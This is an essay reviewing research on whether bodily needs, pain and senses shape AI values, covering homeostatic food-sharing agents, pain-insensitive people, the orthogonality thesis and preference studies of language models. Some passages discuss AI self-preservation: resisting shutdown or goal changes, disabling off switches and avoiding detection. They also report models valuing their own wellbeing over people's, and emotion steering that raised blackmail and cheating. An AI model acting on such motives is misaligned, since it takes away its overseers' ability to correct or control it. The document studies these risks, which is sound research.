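Only the two Possessors that shared their partner's hunger learned to help reliably. Of these, the one that could not observe its partner passed food very often, whether or not the partner needed it, while the one that could was more likely to pass food when its partner was hungry. A Possessor that observed its partner's hunger without sharing it behaved much like one that did neither.

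The researchers' settings show why. An agent with high energy has a drive of about 0.05, and one with low energy has a drive of about 3.00. The table below uses these values for a well-fed Possessor with a hungry partner and gives the average drives expected after one step.

| Possessor's choice | Own drive | Partner's drive | Total without sharing | Total with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
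| Pass the food | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

The Possessor has a 10% chance of losing energy if it passes the food. If it counts only its own drive, it does better to eat the food even though it is full, and its partner starves. If it shares its partner's drive, it does better to pass the food.

Yoshida and Man got similar results in two more complicated worlds. In one, both agents moved around a field and could no longer move when their energy fell too low. Agents that shared their partner's drive learned to fetch food for a stranded partner.

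These results are clear, but they follow closely from the design, because agents helped when the researchers made a partner's need part of what the agents were trying to reduce. An earlier version of the study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), likewise concludes that an agent needs some motivation beyond its own homeostasis to help. The agents were tiny networks in worlds where food never ran out. The study didn't measure caution, so it can't support the claim that internal penalties would make an AI system avoid overconfident mistakes.

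### People who cannot feel pain

Researchers can test part of the claim by studying the few people born with congenital insensitivity to pain. If concern about other people's pain develops from feeling one's own, these people should have difficulty recognising or caring about others' pain. Danziger, Prkachin and Willer's *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006) compared 12 of them with people who feel pain normally. The 12 had shown no discomfort when researchers pricked or pinched them, pressed hard on their skin, or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C. The Neurocritic's *Misery and Empathy* (2006) describes the tests in more detail.

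| Test | People insensitive to pain, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Rate the pain in a written situation, such as having a tooth drilled without a painkiller | No difference |
| Judge pain from facial expressions | Very similar |
| Answer a questionnaire about emotional empathy | No difference |
| Rate the pain in videos of accidents that show no faces and contain no cries | Lower and more varied ratings, with weaker emotional reactions |

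Among the people insensitive to pain, judgments of others' pain depended strongly on how empathetic the person judging was. The control group showed no such link. Danziger and colleagues concluded that people can feel empathy for pain they have never had, but may badly underestimate it when the person in pain shows no distress, unless they are empathetic enough to make up for their lack of experience.

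A 2009 brain-imaging study by Danziger and others suggests how some people insensitive to pain compensate. As Barratt explains, the control group seemed to simulate the pain they saw in a more bodily way. In the people insensitive to pain, and only in them, higher empathy scores went with more activity in areas involved in taking another person's perspective. In Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine*, the researcher Marco Loggia points out that most people do something similar at times. A man can sympathise with menstrual pain, and anyone can sympathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

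These findings resemble those on people born blind, who learn a lot from language about how things look but differ from sighted people on some details. If the findings carry over to AI, a model that had learned about pain from text would judge a written description of an injury well but might underestimate an injury in a video if the person made no sound. That mistake would be dangerous in a robot caring for frail people. This is only a guess, because such a model would have learned from different evidence than blind people and might never have had to judge an accident by sight. The shortage of feelings in models' word associations doesn't settle the question either.

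The study makes it hard to argue that someone must have felt pain to be concerned for others. But it involved only 12 people and measured their ratings, not whether they helped anyone. The participants also felt hunger, tiredness, fear and loneliness, and had grown up among people who looked after them, so the study can't show whether a being with no bodily needs would develop concern for others.

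Pain seems to influence the moral judgments of people who can feel it. Xiao, Zhu and Luo (2015), in *Experiencing Physical Pain Leads to More Sympathetic Moral Judgments*, used ice to cause pain and found that people then rated themselves as more empathetic and judged others more sympathetically. In *Deontological Dilemma Response Tendencies and Sensorimotor Representations of Harm to Others*, a brain-imaging study by Christov-Moore and colleagues, some people's brains responded more strongly to the sight of others in pain, in areas that also process one's own pain. These people were later less willing to cause harm in moral dilemmas, even when the harm would have led to a better outcome. The imaging result is a correlation, and both studies involved people who already cared about others, so they suggest that pain can adjust a person's values, but not that it creates them.

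### Whether a vulnerable machine would be safer

Needs also make animals fight over food and defend themselves, and a machine with needs might do the same. Almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. If staying intact were the goal, as Man and Damasio propose, the system would still have that reason after finishing every task people had given it. A system that learned to anticipate its needs, like the animals that learned to prepare for ethanol, might also store power or disable an off switch before anyone had threatened it.

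The same problem appears in the proponents' own arguments. Crable warns that threatening to shut down an AI for behaving badly could just teach it to avoid detection. The threat could have that effect only on an AI that was trying to keep running, which is the kind of machine Man and Damasio want to build.

Set points offer some protection against endless accumulation. A homeostatic system gains nothing by going beyond them, whereas a system that earns a point for every dollar it makes can always gain by making more. But a system whose needs are met now still has a motive to guard against later shortages. The uncoupled Possessor kept eating when it was full because passing up a single meal carried a 10% risk of losing energy.

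Defenders of vulnerable machines reply that they never meant vulnerability to be enough on its own. Damasio says in Crable's article that an empathic AI must "plan and behave as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Kadambi and colleagues cite research on shared drives and hope that alignment could emerge if people and machines were sensitive to each other's needs. Yoshida and Man's experiment supports this reply and the objection equally, since agents helped when they shared their partner's drive but let the partner starve when they had only their own needs. If the orthogonality thesis is right that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, making such agents more intelligent would not be enough to make them help.

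So the helping comes mostly from sharing the other's need, and it is unclear why the machine must also have needs of its own. A designer could remove the Possessor's own drive from the formula and keep only its partner's. The well-fed Possessor's total would then be 1.50 if it ate and 0.03 if it passed the food, so it would still help, and it would have no need of its own to defend. Yoshida and Man did not test this version. In their world such an agent would never feed itself and the run would soon end, but a robot whose owners charged and repaired it would not have that problem.

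Another of their experiments provides a better argument for giving a machine needs. The Possessor could no longer read its partner's energy directly. It received only an outward "expression", five numbers that the simulation calculated from the partner's internal state. The Possessor learned what these expressions meant by comparing its own expressions with its own states, which an agent with no internal states could not have done. In a small corridor world, pairs survived for only about 300 to 370 steps on average when the Possessor did not share its partner's drive. They survived for about 2,150 steps when it shared the drive it inferred from the expressions, and for 2,600 to 2,800 when it also received information about the partner as an observation.

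But the simulation used the same rule to turn every agent's state into an expression, and people and robots share no such rule. A robot with a low battery doesn't look like a hungry person. People insensitive to pain can still judge other people's pain well from their faces, and a machine could perhaps learn to do this from examples that people have labelled. To the researchers' surprise, pairs survived for more than 1,100 steps even when the Possessor had never learned what the expressions meant, so accurate reading of the partner can't fully explain survival in the simulation.

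Sharing someone's need could also go wrong in ways the experiments did not allow for. An agent that gets relief when its partner looks better could make the partner hide its distress, if that were easier than helping.

With a weight of 0.5 on its partner's drive, an agent counts its own need twice as heavily as its partner's. If both are hungry and there is only one meal, eating it lowers the agent's total drive by about 2.9, while giving it away lowers the total by about 1.5, so the agent eats. A robot designed like this would look after itself first in an emergency. Raising the weight above 1 would make it put people first, but the higher the weight, the less the robot's own vulnerability would affect what it does.

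## Whether an AI without a body would have alien values

An AI system has alien values if its set of values falls outside the range found among humans. People who expect this often point to the system's lack of a body, but bodily needs are only one possible source of values. A system's values can also come from its training objective and the human writing it learns from.

| System | Objective chosen by developers | Human writing | Bodily needs |
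|---|---|---|---|
| Animal on another planet | No | No | Yes |
| AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program | Yes | No | No |
| Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents | Yes | No | Simulated |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | No |

AlphaZero and a language model both lack a body, but only the language model learned from people. The lack of a body therefore can't explain any large difference in what the two systems pursue.

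### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A superb planner could have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

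Many people object that a sufficiently intelligent being would work out what is good and then want it. Hume's view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire would answer this objection, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. He argues that even if some moral beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could override them. A brilliant planner could also lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about all his future pain except on Tuesdays. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

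Bostrom thinks an AI could be less like us than an extraterrestrial would be. An extraterrestrial would have evolved, so it would probably have motives to do with food, air, temperature, injury, predators and offspring. An AI need not care about any of these. In this comparison, the familiar motives come from evolution and hardly depend on the senses, since even an alien that perceived its world entirely through radio waves would need food.

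The thesis is about which minds are possible and offers little guidance on which ones developers will build. Bostrom also thought it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with human-like values. Language models complicate that claim, because training them on a very simple objective, predicting text, teaches them a great deal about what people want. He expected a digital mind copied from a human brain to inherit that person's motives, unless the copying corrupted them. A language model might inherit similar motives in a weaker form from human writing.

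### What bodies need and people seldom write about

Human writing may leave out part of what matters to people. According to an argument that has circulated among people who work on AI alignment (making AI systems act on human values), the body has values of its own. It regulates blood pressure, blood sugar, temperature and acidity, fights infections and repairs wounds, mostly without the brain's awareness. If people had conscious access to all this, they would not have needed to dissect corpses to learn anatomy. On this view, a system that learns only from what people say and choose would miss most of what their bodies maintain.

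Suppose a self-driving car is about to crash. It needs information about which impacts cause which injuries, as well as about its passengers' wish to live. A dancer might want it to protect her knees, while a professor might care more about his eyes and hands.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because the dancer can tell the car about her knees. Medical textbooks also cover much of what the brain is unaware of, and a language model that has learned from them can describe how the body regulates blood acidity better than most people can. Text is more likely to lack things that nobody has had a reason to record, such as exactly how a cramped seat feels after three hours. The models' poor ratings of movement are consistent with such a gap.

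It is also doubtful that everything the body does counts as a value. Evolution shaped bodies to reproduce, but many people use contraception, and few of them would want an AI to favour reproduction over their own choice.

The argument is mainly about what an AI should protect rather than what it would want for itself. The two are connected if a system learns its own priorities from human writing, because it might then give bodily needs too little weight. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models list fewer feelings than people do, which is at most weak evidence of this.

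### Why the values might be similar anyway

People fill their writing with praise, blame, advice, laws and stories about characters who want things. A model that predicts what a character will do next has to represent what that character wants. A developer who then trains the model to play a helpful assistant can draw on all of this, so the model might end up with roughly human priorities without ever having had a need.

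Another argument for similarity is based on innate drives rather than text. In an online forum discussion of how many human drives are innate, one writer argued that the brain is mostly a general learning system driven by curiosity and by "empowerment", a drive to gain influence over one's surroundings. He thought hunger and thirst couldn't provide enough of a signal to train a brain because they fade quickly once satisfied. In his view, any capable artificial agent would also need curiosity or empowerment and would absorb its longer-term values from human culture, so truly alien values would require an alien cultural history.

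Researchers can define empowerment as the mutual information between an agent's actions and what happens next, which measures how much the choice of action affects the outcome. If each action reliably leads to a different outcome, and the agent is equally likely to choose any of them, the value is

log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes)

A robot that can move in four directions in an open room has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a cupboard where every attempt to move leaves it in the same place, it has log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so this drive would push it to get out and stay out.

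If a robot were driven to increase its influence and measured that influence through its own observations, its sensors would affect what it tried to do. It would gain nothing from being able to choose between two positions it couldn't tell apart. A text-only system observes only text, so the same drive would push it to influence what people write to it. A missing sense could therefore turn an ordinary motive into an unusual one. This is a prediction about a possible system, since developers train language models mainly on other objectives.

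The other writer thought that evolution had also given people pride, a desire for revenge and a sense of fairness because these helped them live in small groups. People seek revenge because they crave it, even when it ruins their other plans. An AI could invent a better solar cell without any such drive. He also thought developers might add drives that no human has, such as a direct reward whenever a certain bank balance rises.

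By the end, the two disagreed less. Both accepted that a machine could have basic drives unlike any human ones, and that one driven only by curiosity and empowerment would be dangerous. If they are right, the motives that machines are most likely to share with us are not the ones that make people kind. Neither had experimental results to settle their remaining disagreements.

An AI without a body might also share the human motive to survive, since it can't pursue its goals once it is switched off. But Bostrom points out that if a program can copy itself or move to another computer, it has little reason to protect a particular machine. It has more reason to prevent anyone from changing its goals, because a surviving copy with different goals would no longer pursue the original ones.

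### Preferences in forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what language models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers, then looked for a set of numbers, called utilities, that would explain the choices.

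Their method treats the utility of each outcome as varying around an average, μ, with a standard deviation, σ. The probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If x is better by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the distance is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the model chooses x about 76% of the time. If the utilities are equal, it chooses x half the time. When one set of utilities predicts nearly all the choices, the preferences are coherent.

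More capable models had more coherent preferences. The largest models had circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options that the researchers sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This suggests the utilities are somewhat related to what models do outside the test, though many answers did not follow them.

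Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. The researchers inferred the ratio between countries by fitting the curve U(N) = a × ln(N) + b to the utility of saving N lives in each country, not by offering GPT-4o that exact trade. If a is 1 for both countries and b is 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life has the same utility as e^2.3 ≈ 10 American ones. The ratio therefore depends on the curve as well as on the choices. Larger models' preferences were also less favourable to having their values changed, as Bostrom's argument would predict, but strongly against gaining power by force.

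Values like these may come from training text rather than from the lack of a body. The utilities of different models became more alike as the models became more capable, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because developers train them on much of the same text. They did not test that explanation, but it fits the results better than missing senses do, since a missing sense would not by itself make a model favour one country over another. GPT-4o also accepts images, so it does not lack visual input entirely.

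Other researchers doubt that such preferences are stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked models about cultural values and had them compare or rate cover letters. Superficial changes to the format often altered the results more than real differences between human cultures do. They also revisited Mazeika and colleagues' comparison of lives from different countries, and found that the result changed when models could choose a neutral option. The original experiment had pooled answers from both orders of the options, so that a model that always picked the first option, for example, would count as indifferent. That deals with a different problem from the lack of a neutral option.

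But pooling can also hide instability. If a model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 57% when it comes second, the pooled figure is 76%, the same as for a model that chooses x 76% of the time in either order. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which measures models' taste in films, defends pooling because single choices are noisy, and it defends forced choices because they prevent evasive answers. These methods are reasonable for finding a general tendency, but a neutral answer about whose life is worth more is not necessarily evasive, and an assistant at work meets each decision in only one format.

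A single ranking may also be too simple. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fitted several rankings at once to choices from the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom to sacrifice. A ranking that protects the vulnerable fitted 59% of people's choices, and one that protects people of high status fitted 26%. People's values therefore vary, and a model that disagrees with the average person may still agree with a large minority.

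The same paper compared two of Google's Gemma models and found almost no correlation (0.06) between their rankings. Neither model has a body, so the lack of one can't explain why they differ. The newer, larger model came closer to people, which suggests that size or training strongly affects a model's moral choices.

### Pain without a body

Bodily pain might seem to be the value that text is least able to convey. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) tested nine models with a simple game. Each model chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points, with the goal of getting as many as possible. With no penalty, every model chose 3 every time. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also cause a momentary feeling of pain, and varied the stated intensity.

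Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ chose the points when the stated pain was mild and gave them up when it was severe. Each extra point on the ten-point pain scale cut the odds that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose 3, the option with both the points and the pain, by about 94%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain. In a second version of the game, which offered pleasure for choosing 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet always chose the points, while GPT-4o gave them up if the promised pleasure was great enough.

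The models received only words. Keeling and colleagues say the game was never meant to show whether a model can feel, but they conclude that some models have detailed knowledge of how strongly pain and pleasure motivate. Some results suggest that the models were responding to particular words rather than to a consistent scale of severity. Command R+ gave up points to avoid "extremely intense" pain but mostly took them again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in 78% of runs with "extremely intense" pain but in only 8% with "excruciating" pain.

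Researchers have since tested whether models' choices reflect more than a reaction to the words "pain" and "pleasure". *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extended the game to rewards and penalties that don't mention either. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) found a direction in the internal numbers of Gemma-2-9B-it, a small Google model, that separated pain from pleasure and tracked their intensity. When the researchers shifted the numbers along this direction, the model's preference between options 2 and 3 changed modestly. The described pain therefore affected the calculation behind the choice, although no single part of the network seemed to control the effect.

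A description of pain may also have the same effect as a description of anything unpleasant. *The Pain Axis* (2026) tried to separate the two. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that researchers found a "pain direction" in 25 models, which responds to harm aimed at the model itself, including repeated rejection of its work. For a person, that would be more like humiliation than a burn. Some of these models had not yet been trained as assistants, so at least in those, the direction came from text.

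*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test in which a model gets unlabelled buttons. Each button would push the model's internal state towards what researchers believe is a good or a bad condition, or do nothing. If the model kept choosing the good button, especially when it started in a bad state, its behaviour would resemble that of an injured animal seeking a painkiller. The resemblance would be stronger than in the points game, because the model couldn't rely on what people have written about the options.

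### Emotion representations in Claude

Emotions are another part of human values that many theorists trace to the body. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They asked the model to write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activations over the stories and subtracted the average over all emotions, which gave a vector, or direction, for that emotion.

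The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583, formatting data 1374, and being trusted with something important 2465. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74).

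To test whether the vectors affected the choices, the researchers added them while the model processed some of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had tied with another would now win about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. In other tests, strengthening the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone or cheat on a task.

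The researchers also repeated the preference test on the model as it was before training as an assistant. Its preferences were already very similar, except that it was less averse to harmful and unsafe tasks. This suggests that text prediction produced most of this model's preferences among these activities, and that later training changed the ones its developers cared about most.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of an emotional state that stays active throughout a conversation. The model's emotion vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, and the model can use earlier text when needed. A hungry animal, by contrast, stays hungry while it attends to something else. The vectors are therefore not the lasting internal variables that internal embodiment requires. The researchers also don't claim that the model feels anything.

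*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions how much the vectors represent. It found that averaging fixed representations of the words in a passage is enough to identify the emotion, even when the passage never names it. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job and his wife contains many words that tend to appear near "desperate". The finding is a fair objection to the claim that the stories reveal deep concepts, but it doesn't explain why adding a vector changes the model's choices.

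*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) points out that emotions in animals reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, and finds no such reorganisation in Claude. On that view, the model has learned how emotions affect what people say and choose, but lacks much of what emotions do in a body. If so, its choices might look human in familiar situations but differ from a person's when a racing heart or exhaustion would have changed that person's mind, though nobody has tested this.

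### Isolating the effect of missing senses

No study appears to have isolated missing senses as the cause of unusual values. Existing models with and without image input usually differ in other ways too, which makes comparisons of their values hard to interpret, as it does in tests of what they know.

The closest experiments change what a model receives when it answers, but not its training. *ABHBench* (2026) gave 12 models the same dilemma, whether to sacrifice an android for information, as a short text and as a video game scene with images and dialogue. Nine chose differently in the two versions, by a lenient statistical standard. GPT-4.1 mini went from always sacrificing the android to never doing so. However, the scene also added a story, and for the smaller models the images did not consistently account for the change.

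*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates the effect of images from the effect of the information in them more carefully, by presenting dilemmas as text, captions and pictures. With pictures, the models' preferences between different groups of people almost disappeared, so visual input can evidently change a model's moral choices. But every model in these experiments had learned from images, so the results don't show what a model would value if it had never been trained on any.

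A better experiment would train three sets of models using the same network design and the same collection of text. The first set would get only the text. The second would also get recordings from cameras, microphones and touch sensors. The third would get the text and written descriptions of those recordings, to separate the effect of sensing from the effect of extra information. Researchers would train several models of each type from different random starting points, give them all the same later training, and then present them with the same written choices. Each choice would need to involve a trade-off, such as a worker's comfort against the speed of a job, and would appear in several formats.

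The figures below are invented. Each is the average difference, in percentage points, between how often two models choose the same option.

| Models compared | If nothing matters | If information matters | If sensing matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two text-only models | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Text only and written descriptions | 5 | 14 | 5 |
| Text only and recordings | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| Written descriptions and recordings | 5 | 5 | 15 |

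The first row shows how much models differ by chance. Only the last column would be evidence that sensing itself changes values. To show that the text-only models' values are alien, researchers would also have to put the choices to a wide range of people, including some born blind, deaf or insensitive to pain, and check whether the models' answers fell outside the full range of human answers.

The same design could test the effect of bodily needs if the researchers gave some models an energy level to maintain. They should vary needs and sensors separately, because a robot with cameras and no needs might have stranger priorities than a blind one that has to keep itself charged.

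Cost is a serious obstacle. Small models are cheap to train, but if Mazeika and colleagues are right, their preferences may be too incoherent to compare. Researchers could instead continue training copies of a large text-only model on the recordings or the descriptions, but this would show only what happens when a system gains a sense after it has learned most of its values from text.

Human writing could also mask the effect, since all the models would learn from people with senses and bodies. To remove that influence, researchers could train agents in a simulated world with no human text, give them different sensors and the same objective, and see whether they come to value different things. These agents couldn't answer written questions, so researchers would have to infer what they valued from what they gave up energy, safety or time to get.
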